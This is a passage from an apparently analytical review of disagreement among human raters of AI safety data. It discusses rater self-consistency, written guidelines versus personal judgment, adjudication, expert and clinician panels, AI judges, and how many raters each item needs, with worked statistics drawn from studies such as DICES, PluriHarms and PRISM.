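discrimination = sum over *s* of P(score < *s* | safe) × P(score = *s* | unsafe)

This equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures.

Mishra and colleagues tested both measures on simulated raters. When raters moved some of their scores down the scale, the ordering measure barely changed, because higher scores still went to more severe images. Discrimination fell, because more of the safe and unsafe images got the same low score. In another simulation, raters gave severe images random scores above 0 and everything else 0. Discrimination stayed about the same, but the ordering measure dropped sharply.

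The results for real groups in DIVE depended on whose judgments they were compared with. When the reference was the trained raters' labels, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. When the reference was the judgments of all the other crowd raters, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the policy guidelines may cover harms to marginalized groups that a general crowd overlooks. A group may score low because its members have a different view of which images are worse, so a low score doesn't show that they were careless or misunderstood the scale.

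The ordering scores also varied with the type of harm. These use the trained raters' labels as the reference:

| Group | Sexual | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Every group's scores tracked the trained raters' labels least well for bias. Black and Latinx raters' ordering scores for bias were less than 0.01 above white raters' score, a difference within the margin of error, and Black raters had the lowest discrimination score for bias (0.48, against 0.51 to 0.54 for the other groups). Mishra and colleagues nonetheless write that Black and Latinx raters were the most responsive to bias, possibly because the guidelines reflect their experiences.

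Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to Kumar and colleagues' survey. Groups for whom religion was important had lower ordering scores when compared with the rest of the crowd. This suggests that religious raters ranked some comments differently and didn't just give higher ratings, although more random rating would also lower the ordering score.

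## Whether raters agree with themselves

A split vote is evidence that raters hold different standards only if each would give the same answer again. If one rater calls a conversation unsafe in March and safe in July, and another called it safe in March, their disagreement in March is weak evidence that their standards differ.

Repeat ratings let researchers split disagreement into two parts. Suppose each rater has some probability *q* of calling an item unsafe whenever they see it. If the occasions are independent, then on average:

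disagreement between two raters = disagreement of a rater with themselves + 2 × variance of *q* across raters

In the earlier example of a 75 to 25 split, two raters disagree 37.5% of the time. If each rater would always repeat their own label, all of that disagreement comes from differences between people. But the rate would be the same if raters didn't differ at all and each had a 75% chance of choosing the majority label. Each rater would then also disagree with themselves 37.5% of the time when asked twice.

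### Labels repeated after weeks or months

In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues had 96 raters in India and the US judge 990 chatbot conversations, apparently the same ones as in DICES-990. Four months later they repeated this with a second pool of 96. Of the 19 people who took part both times, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199.

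These counts are hard to interpret because the researchers don't report how many answers each person gave twice. With 25 questions per conversation, nobody could have repeated more than 24,750 answers, so the least consistent rater changed at least 13% of their repeated answers. For comparison, the average distance between raters' answers implies that two people disagreed on about 7% of the safety questions. The eight people who changed fewer than ten answers may have been very consistent, or may have seen few conversations twice.

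On about a quarter of the conversations, the 40 raters split nearly evenly between safe and unsafe, with 15 to 25 on each side. Raters may have held firm but opposing views on these conversations, or most may have been unsure.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured self-agreement as a rate. They chose 50 items for each of four language tasks, all with high disagreement in their original labels, and had the same Americans label them twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who started, 16 finished. The last column applies the formula above to their results:

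| Task | Two raters agree | Rater agrees with own earlier label | Share of disagreement due to stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

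On these items, most of the disagreement between raters is no larger than raters' disagreement with themselves. Individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless raters don't explain this. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), an earlier study of hate speech labels, found almost the same average self-agreement, 74.5%.

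The shares in the last column are rough, since they come from 16 people. They also apply only to contested items, and self-agreement is presumably higher on clear ones. Some raters may have remembered their first answers, which would inflate the stable share. Even so, the largest share is surprisingly for a question about logic, not the one about offensiveness. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had expected people to be more stable on social questions than on linguistic ones, but the data didn't support this.

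They also hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. An item would be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but each gave the same answer twice, and ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled if they also disagreed with themselves. To check this, two researchers read the items and sorted them into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their sorting did not match the agreement rates, and they barely agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for the reference task). The diagnosis might still be right in principle, but with 16 raters, an item's self-agreement has a margin of error of about 20 points, so many items would be misclassified by chance.

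Raters can have an opinion and still change their answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people changed their response to the same moral scenario about 6% to 20% of the time, and distinguishes legitimate changes in moral reasoning from lapses of attention and other arbitrary causes. A developer would want to follow the legitimate changes and ignore the arbitrary ones, but both appear in the data as a changed label.

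Few researchers collect repeat labels. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found 56 that reported self-agreement, over half of them on machine translation. Shvets (2026) writes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that self-agreement is still reported far less often than agreement between people.

### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types:

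| Type | What the answer reflects | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the rater answers because the task requires it | Show the same item again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
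| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a fault in the form | Reverse the order of responses; look for illogical scores | Fix the form or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes | Check that answers hold across occasions, wordings and orders, and fit the rater's answers on related items | Train on it |

The first two types are hard to separate by behavior alone, because a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and use the content being rated to decide between them. They call a large swing in someone's rating of a greeting a non-attitude, because they can't think of a reason to prefer one score to another. A similar swing for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model counts as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either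 balanced or evasive.

### Repeated responses in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for accidental repeat ratings, since neither was designed to collect them. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, the researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored very similar material. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (19.9%).

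Only 65 of the 136 pairs involve identical responses. In the rest, the two texts differed at least slightly, so the person may have had a reason to score them differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate of conflicting scores, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at what is supposed to be the same similarity threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the gap. The larger set may match prompts and ignore responses. PRISM has 8,011 conversations that open with up to four competing responses, which would give up to about 48,000 such pairs. If the larger set was built this way, the 54.9% mostly reflects people scoring competing responses differently, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to do. The claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on over half of similar pairs (56.4%) seems to be based on this larger set.

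The clearest evidence that raters are inconsistent is 44 cases in which a rater gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

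All 25 non-attitudes involve either greetings, thanks and similar exchanges (18 cases) or factual questions (7). Only four of the 44 cases concern contested values, and none of those is a non-attitude, so the classification does not directly support the paper's claim that non-attitudes are common in value judgments. The paper's argument that the categories are meaningful is also partly circular, because it relies on their link to content type, which the researchers used to assign the categories.

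The 44 cases can't show how often people are inconsistent, either, because Ghafouri and colleagues included only pairs that differed by 15 points or more. Some of the changes may also be reasonable. PRISM participants saw several responses at once, so a plain greeting might deserve a higher score when the responses beside it were worse.

### Seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful 150 requests were, but nobody rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead found seven pairs of similarly worded requests, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, each from one person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 (35.7%).

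But Ghafouri and colleagues consider only three of the seven pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected raters to find one request more harmful. For instance, one request asks how to gain the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asks the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. About 106 of the 240 gaps go in the direction they expected. (The paper's body and appendix define the categories differently, and only the appendix's definitions fit the total of 240.) Without those 106, the rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%. The paper's stricter rate, which also leaves out moderate gaps on equivalent pairs, is 11.6%.

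Whether the paired requests are equivalent is also open to dispute. One pair consists of two requests for ways to override safety systems in a nuclear reactor. The first mentions rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second mentions maximizing power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored them 100 and 0. Raters as a group gave them 79.6 and 64.7, so many of them saw a difference in the same direction. They may have reacted to alarming words or may have thought the first request more dangerous.

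Another supposedly equivalent pair is about how to reverse-engineer an app, but only one version includes "without exploiting them". In a pair about self-injury, however, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a similar phrase, "to avoid them", to lower the harm score. A single researcher set all the expected directions, which they list as a limitation. Only 15 people took part in a follow-up survey of wording effects, so the 13% who changed their scores by 15 points or more were two people.

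### Consistency and strictness

In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues overstate both effects of filtering out inconsistent raters, writing that it flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points.

When the PluriHarms raters are split at the median of an inconsistency score, the more consistent half gives harm ratings that average 13.19 points higher. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

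To measure the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority label. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the label of 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results, although no developer would apply both filters. Splitting the raters at random would also change some labels, because PluriHarms consists mostly of borderline requests, but they don't report that comparison.

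The inconsistency score itself doesn't use repeat ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues had language models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

Li and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a stable preference and a ratio near 1 as a weak or absent one. But they deliberately included requests of different severity, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. For example, if two themes each contain a mild, a moderate and a severe request, a rater who scores them 10, 50 and 90 in both themes has a ratio of 1.25. A rater who gives every request in the first theme 90 and every request in the second 20 has a ratio of 0. The ratio makes the second rater look more reliable, even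 though that rater ignored severity.

A ceiling effect could also contribute to the link between consistency and strictness, which is strong (a correlation of −0.65). People who score most requests near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by the rater's own expected variance removes the simplest form of this problem, since a rater who bunches all scores together has a small numerator and a small denominator. It doesn't remove the problem when only some themes reach the ceiling. In this example, the strict rater perceives the same differences as the lenient one but adds 40 points to every score, up to the maximum of 100:

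| | First severe theme | Second severe theme | Mild theme | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 80, 100 | 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40 | 0.33 |
| Strict rater | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 80 | 0.27 |

The strict rater looks more consistent only because the scale ends at 100. With one severe theme, the result reverses slightly (0.31 for the strict rater and 0.29 for the lenient one), so the size and direction of the effect depend on how many themes reach the ceiling. The paper's appendices include no test for this effect. Researchers could test for it by repeating the analysis on the released data without the themes in which a rater's scores bunch near 0 or 100.

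Another result in the appendices weakens the case for removing raters. In a statistical model of the ratio, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variance that the model divides up, while differences between themes account for about half. No demographic or psychological trait in the model clearly predicted a rater's inconsistency. The ratio therefore depends more on the theme than on the rater, and filtering raters would leave most of its variation in place.

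### Inattention, noise models and cost

Inattention could explain much of this inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. Their data give some support to the claim about wording and content, but they show no analysis of attention checks. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are what one would expect from someone moving the slider without much thought. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues accept that inattention may explain part of their result.

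Another objection is that better statistical models can account for the noise, for instance by estimating each rater's reliability and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that their four types call for different remedies. A model can give a confusing question less weight, but the developer still has to rewrite it. This is a good reason to investigate why answers are inconsistent. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't easily handle inconsistency that leans towards leniency, but this argument depends on the disputed ratio. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

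A basic check costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. However, with 20 repeats and true self-agreement of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 19 points. The check would expose someone who answers at random among several options, but it couldn't rank ordinary raters, whose self-agreement in the two-week study differed by only 14 points from lowest to highest. Pooling the repeats across raters would give a developer a good estimate of how much disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

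### Disagreement that still reflects values

Some findings about raters' values hold up even if raters' answers are unstable. If people change their answers at random, the measured correlation between attitudes and ratings tends to weaken. Sap and colleagues' finding that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive is therefore hard to explain as noise, and the true relationship may be stronger than the one they measured. The same applies to differences between groups averaged over many items, if the groups are large enough.

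A split vote on a single item is weak evidence of a stable difference between the raters. On the contested texts in Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues' offensiveness task, two raters disagreed 31.7% of the time, but stable differences between people accounted for only about 6 of those percentage points. Even those 6 points may partly reflect different readings of the word "offensive", because a person can apply the same reading consistently for years.

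## Written rules, expert raters and adjudication

To reduce disagreement in their labels, developers can write rules for raters to apply, hire specialists, or have someone settle the items raters disagree on. Many safety datasets combine these methods.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. In descriptive labeling, raters are asked for their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive labeling, they are asked to set their own views aside and apply the developer's rule. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues think most datasets fall somewhere in between and serve neither purpose well.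 For example, one set of hate speech guidelines has 11 criteria, but one is whether a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion.

In prescriptive labeling, a split vote means that a rater has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. In descriptive labeling, the split may instead reflect raters' different beliefs.

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference by randomly assigning 60 raters in the UK to three groups of 20. All of them labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were chosen because three earlier raters had split two to one on each.

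| Question | Guidance | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group or its members. Raters who received it agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed on. A developer who gives raters only a brief definition of "harmful" is therefore probably collecting their personal opinions.

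The experiment measured whether raters agreed with each other, not whether they applied the guidelines as the researchers intended. The posts were also very short. Detailed instructions don't always work this well. For *LionGuard* (2024), a classifier for locally specific unsafe content, 95 crowd workers labeled nearly 12,000 texts using detailed instructions. All three raters of a text agreed on whether it was unsafe only 52.9% of the time, which implies that any given pair agreed about 69% of the time. *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, revised its rules over three rounds of 100 examples. Its raters all had a background in gender studies but still agreed only moderately about what was sexist.

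### How adjudication works

Adjudication usually follows a written rule and begins where raters disagree about how to apply it.

| Step | What it records | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| Raters label each item independently | Each person's judgment | Their reasons, unless the form asks for them |
| The developer flags items with split votes | Which items are contested | Mistakes that every rater made |
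| Raters discuss the item and try to agree | A joint label | The original votes, and the view of whoever gives way |
| A senior person decides if they can't agree | That person's judgment | How many raters disagreed with it |
| The developer revises the rule, and raters recheck earlier labels | A reason that applies to later items | The fact that the case was disputed |

A developer can avoid all of these losses by saving the original votes and discussion notes along with the final label.

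*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, documents its procedure unusually well. In the first two stages, two raters discussed any disagreement, and a senior researcher in learning sciences decided if they couldn't agree. In the third stage, three raters voted, and the senior researcher decided only when all three chose different labels, which happened on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). That figure understates disagreement because it leaves out two-to-one splits. The researcher also reviewed 57 of 1,500 items whose labels from the first two stages conflicted, removing 21 and flagging the other 36 so users can find them or test a model without them.

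Raters for *AEGIS* (2024), a content safety dataset, got more training in the rule. Project leads rechecked 15 of every 100 items and sent raters corrections that cited the guidelines. They also kept a sheet of example questions up to date and held group training about every two weeks. Raters could revise their own labels but were told not to look at anyone else's, which kept them from copying each other. The leads' corrections still pushed raters toward the leads' reading of the rule.

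Reviewing only the items that raters disagree on can miss many errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions, which they divided into short sections. The first raters disagreed on 402 of 1,741 sections. GPT-5 then found possible errors in another 389 that no rater had flagged. Medical experts reviewed the disputed sections, including 592 that GPT-5 had flagged, and confirmed an error in 530 of the 592. The experts saw comments from GPT-5 and the first raters before settling on an answer, which may have influenced them. Even so, there were probably many errors that none of the first raters caught.

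The experts also disagreed with each other, even though these were questions of fact, on which adjudication should work best. Two experts judged each of 114 sections and agreed on 81% of them. But they found errors in almost every section, so chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, and alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.05. When one expert judged a section free of errors, the other agreed only 15% of the time.

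Using AI models to choose which items to review can also bias a benchmark. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of how well models detect mental health crises, a psychologist reviewed 131 of 600 items because the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. The psychologist could keep or change each label, but never saw items where the human raters and the models made the same mistake. Corrections made this way will tend to bring the labels closer to those models' answers, which makes the models look more accurate.

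### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

Specialists might agree with each other more than crowd workers do because they share training and professional standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then independently scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

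Single-rater reliability, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.269 overall. An estimated 27% of the variation in scores therefore came from real differences between responses, and the rest came from inconsistency and differences between raters. Reliability was lowest for boundaries and disclaimers (0.087), likelihood of harm (0.161) and severity of harm (0.186). It was highest for active listening (0.295), but even that was well below the usual minimum of 0.40.

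In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would discourage someone from seeking help. Expert C emphasized cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. On boundaries, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. A accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

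Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could resolve such differences. They argue that longer discussion might only produce conformity, and that one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They also argue that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists. This is a good reason not to present an adjudicated label as the truth, but a developer may still need to choose a policy.

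Part of the disagreement about boundaries may come from the scoring guide. A score of 2 means that the response has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A score of 4 requires the response to state the chatbot's role clearly and recommend professional care where needed. A response that recommends professional care but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. A developer could instead ask whether the response identifies itself as AI and, separately, whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably give the same answers to both questions. Someone would still have to decide whether a response without a disclaimer is acceptable, but that would be a single policy decision instead of 360 separate disagreements.

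The harm results are harder to interpret. Jafari and colleagues' guide defines 5 as no harm, so if C followed it, C's high harm scores (4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood) mean that C saw very little danger. But Jafari and colleagues took them to mean that C saw more danger than the other raters. If most responses score near the top of the scale, reliability can be low even when raters give similar scores, because the responses differ so little from each other. On severity, the psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.37 to 0.55 points, depending on which model wrote the response.

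Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. A constant gap in strictness could also produce a negative value, even if no rater's scores vary. For example, if one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, alpha is about −1.

The study shows that specialists can disagree widely after training, but not how often they do. Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists partly for their different orientations. With only one psychiatrist per orientation, the effect of clinical philosophy can't be separated from that of personal strictness. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from individual psychiatrists scoring inconsistently.

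### Clinicians who agreed

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got much higher agreement on a similar subject. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company, rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed signs of suicide risk. Three of them rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have. Alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

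On an earlier version of the test, two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time, according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025). The test's developers blamed limited training and unclear answer options, and revised both. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings differed 17% of the time (229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings). The conversations and the answer options had changed too, so better instructions may not account for all of the improvement. *VERA-MH* (2026) says that narrower questions and a structure that guides raters from one question to the next helped clinicians and AI judges agree.

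Bentley and colleagues used the rating chosen by at least two of the three clinicians as the final label. All three agreed on 336 of 450 ratings and split two to one on 113. In the remaining case, all three differed, so the psychologist's rating was used. The final labels don't show that some disagreements were serious. The most common kind, at 27.5% of mismatched pairs, was one clinician choosing "Best Practice" and another "High Potential for Harm".

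These clinicians worked for the company that developed the test, and they trained together on its form. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the form consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might have written a different form.

### Agreement within one team

Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, tested what happens when several teams write rules for the same task. Six pairs of researchers rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair started from the same one-sentence definitions and developed its own rules, as courts in different countries develop their own precedents.

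Two pairs of raters followed the full procedure. The partners rated 50 replies independently, discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes, and rated the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average Cohen's kappa reached 0.7, then moved to a new set. Both pairs reached the threshold on two sets. The other four pairs rated new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7. Some of the high agreement may therefore have come from raters remembering their decisions about particular replies.

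Members of the two successful pairs agreed less with the other pair than with their own partner. The pairs defined appropriateness similarly but had different rules for information content. The first pair scored how specific a reply was, while the second considered its length and whether its claims were correct. The first pair's guide gives "Park street is great" as an example of a 4. Under the second pair's guide, the same reply would probably score 2, because it is a single sentence with little information.

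Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's written rules to crowd workers who had matched that pair's ratings well in a trial. Kappa for information content was 0.09 among workers using the first pair's rules and 0.20 among those using the second pair's. Between the two groups it was 0.13, so workers using the first pair's rules agreed with each other no more than they agreed with workers using the second pair's. Much of what the researchers had agreed on was apparently missing from their written guides.

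Workers for the other four pairs had an average kappa for humanlikeness of 0.37 with the same rules and 0.22 with different rules. For appropriateness, the averages were 0.42 and 0.38, so the choice of rules mattered much less. The study covers general quality rather than harm, and all the researchers were co-authors of the paper. But harm seems at least as open to interpretation as information content, so high agreement within one safety team is weak evidence that another team would produce the same labels.

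### Whether rules only move the disagreement

Röttger and colleagues make a strong practical case for written rules where a developer wants one kind of behavior. A model can learn to apply a single policy consistently, and raters' disagreements show where the rule is unclear. Outsiders can also read and object to the rule, but only if the developer publishes it. The guidelines Facebook's moderators used ran to 300 pages and became known through a whistleblower in 2021.

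The main objection is that a rule moves the disagreement from the raters to the people who write the rule. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one belief to encode can exclude minority views, especially if marginalized people have no part in the choice. In their own experiment, for example, the raters who applied the guidelines were not asked for their own opinions about which posts were hateful, though they probably disagreed as much as the raters who were asked.

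The objection is right, but it is a better reason to open up the writing of rules than to do without them. A majority vote also sets a standard, but that standard is unwritten and depends on who was hired. A published rule at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The objection is more serious when a few like-minded people write the rule in private, because their views may differ from other people's. The 34% disagreement between experts and crowd raters in DICES suggests this. Whether the targeted group should have the final say over such a rule is a separate question.

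Developers could measure how far a rule departs from raters' views by asking some raters for their own opinions on the same items. They could also have two teams write guidelines from the same policy and compare the resulting labels. If the labels differ widely, the policy has left important decisions to the guideline writers.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Some developers now use AI models instead of human raters to apply written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles, and a model uses them to revise its responses and to judge which of two responses is less harmful. Raters don't judge those comparisons, so their disagreement can't appear in the labels. People can still disagree when they choose and word the principles, and when they check the model's judgments.

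Other projects divide the labeling between humans and AI models. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, human raters vote on whether a whole conversation is unsafe. If they vote unsafe, a jury of AI models decides whether the assistant's response was harmful, since the assistant may have refused a dangerous request. The human votes can show disagreement about the conversation, but not about the response alone.

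An AI judge's labels are much more consistent from run to run than human raters' labels are from person to person. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four models five times on the same conversations, alpha between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. Alpha between the four models was 0.78, about the same as between clinicians. A developer who uses only one model therefore gets consistent labels, but a different model would have labeled some items differently.

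Checks against human labels can also miss the difficult cases. In *LionGuard*, the AI labels matched the human labels on 94% of the texts where the human raters were unanimous and the AI raters were too. The paper left texts on which the human raters disagreed for future work.

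## How many raters each item needs

Detailed rules reduce disagreement but don't end it, so a developer still has to decide how many people should rate each item. Most follow a convention. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) describes three raters per item as typical, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) says that most researchers settle for one to five. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the custom of collecting three to five labels to machine learning research from 2008 that wasn't about testing models.

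The right number of raters depends on what the developer wants to know. One rater per item can be best for finding out which of two models is more accurate, but it can't show whether a minority of raters objects to a response.

### What a few votes can show

Suppose 60% of the people a developer could recruit would call a response unsafe. Five of them, chosen at random, will return the wrong majority label 32% of the time, because three or more of the five happen to come from the other 40%. The table gives the chance of a wrong majority for other splits and panel sizes:

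| Share who would choose the more popular label | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 75% | 16% | 10% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Using five raters instead of three barely reduces error when opinion is closely divided. With a 60 to 40 split, it takes about 65 raters to reduce the error to 5%. Such splits are common in safety data. Many votes in Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues' 2023 study were nearly even.

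Small panels also miss minority views. If 20% of people would object to a response, a panel of three raters will include nobody who objects 51% of the time (0.8³), and a panel of ten will include nobody who objects 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Fourteen raters are enough to bring this below 5%. Any procedure that sends only split votes to a reviewer is affected, because three raters will be unanimous on 52% of items that divide people 80 to 20, and the reviewer will never see those items.

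A single objection is weak evidence that a real minority objects. If raters mistakenly mark harmless responses unsafe 5% of the time, a panel of ten will produce at least one such mark on 40% of harmless responses. Two or more objections are better evidence, because they would appear on 9% of harmless responses, compared with 62% of the responses that a fifth of people object to.

A developer who wants to know the share of people who object needs more raters still. The standard error of a vote share is:

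standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*)

Here *p* is the true share and *K* is the number of raters. If the true share is 60%, the standard error with five raters is 22 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is about 43 points either way. With 100 raters, the standard error falls to 5 points and the margin of error to about 10.

This arithmetic assumes that the developer draws raters at random from the population of interest. A hundred raters from an unrepresentative pool give a precise estimate of that pool's opinion, which may differ from the public's.

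### Two simulated models and a fixed budget

Developers often collect ratings to find out which of two models is better. A budget of 1,000 ratings could pay for one rating on each of 1,000 items or 100 ratings on each of ten items. No real dataset is large enough to compare all the options, so Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated the ratings:

1. For each item, the simulator draws the probability that a rater will choose each label. These probabilities come from a distribution fitted to a real dataset, so the simulated items are clear or contested about as often as the real ones.
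2. It uses the probabilities to generate *K* human ratings of the item.
3. Model A answers *K* times with the same probabilities as the human raters. Model B is slightly worse, because the simulator mixes random noise into its probabilities. In the main results, the noise has a weight of 30%. If raters call an item unsafe 80% of the time and the noise for that item is 10% unsafe, model B says "unsafe" 59% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%).
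4. The researchers score how closely each model matches the human ratings, then test whether the difference is larger than two equally good models would produce by chance. A budget is sufficient if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

The experiments used budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 raters per item. The datasets were DICES-350, D3CODE, Kumar and colleagues' toxicity comments, and two sets of labels for tweets about jobs.

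The results depended heavily on how the researchers scored the models. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common label. Total variation compares the full vote shares. If 60% of raters and 80% of the model's answers say "unsafe", they differ by 0.2 on each of the two labels, so total variation is 0.4. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for each measure and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. The last column, calculated from these, is the number of items the budget would cover:

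| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item | Total variation: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3CODE | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

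In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure. Pandita, Korn and colleagues report that this smallest sufficient number of ratings almost always involved more than ten raters per item. For accuracy, however, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. Korn and Welty's advice that developers often need more than ten raters per item therefore applies to measures of the whole distribution of ratings. For accuracy, they recommend rating more items.

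The last column is a reason not to copy these designs. One of them puts the whole budget into a single tweet. Six to eight items are enough in the simulation because model B has the same amount of noise added to every item. A real model may do well on most subjects and badly on medical advice, and a test with eight items could easily miss this.

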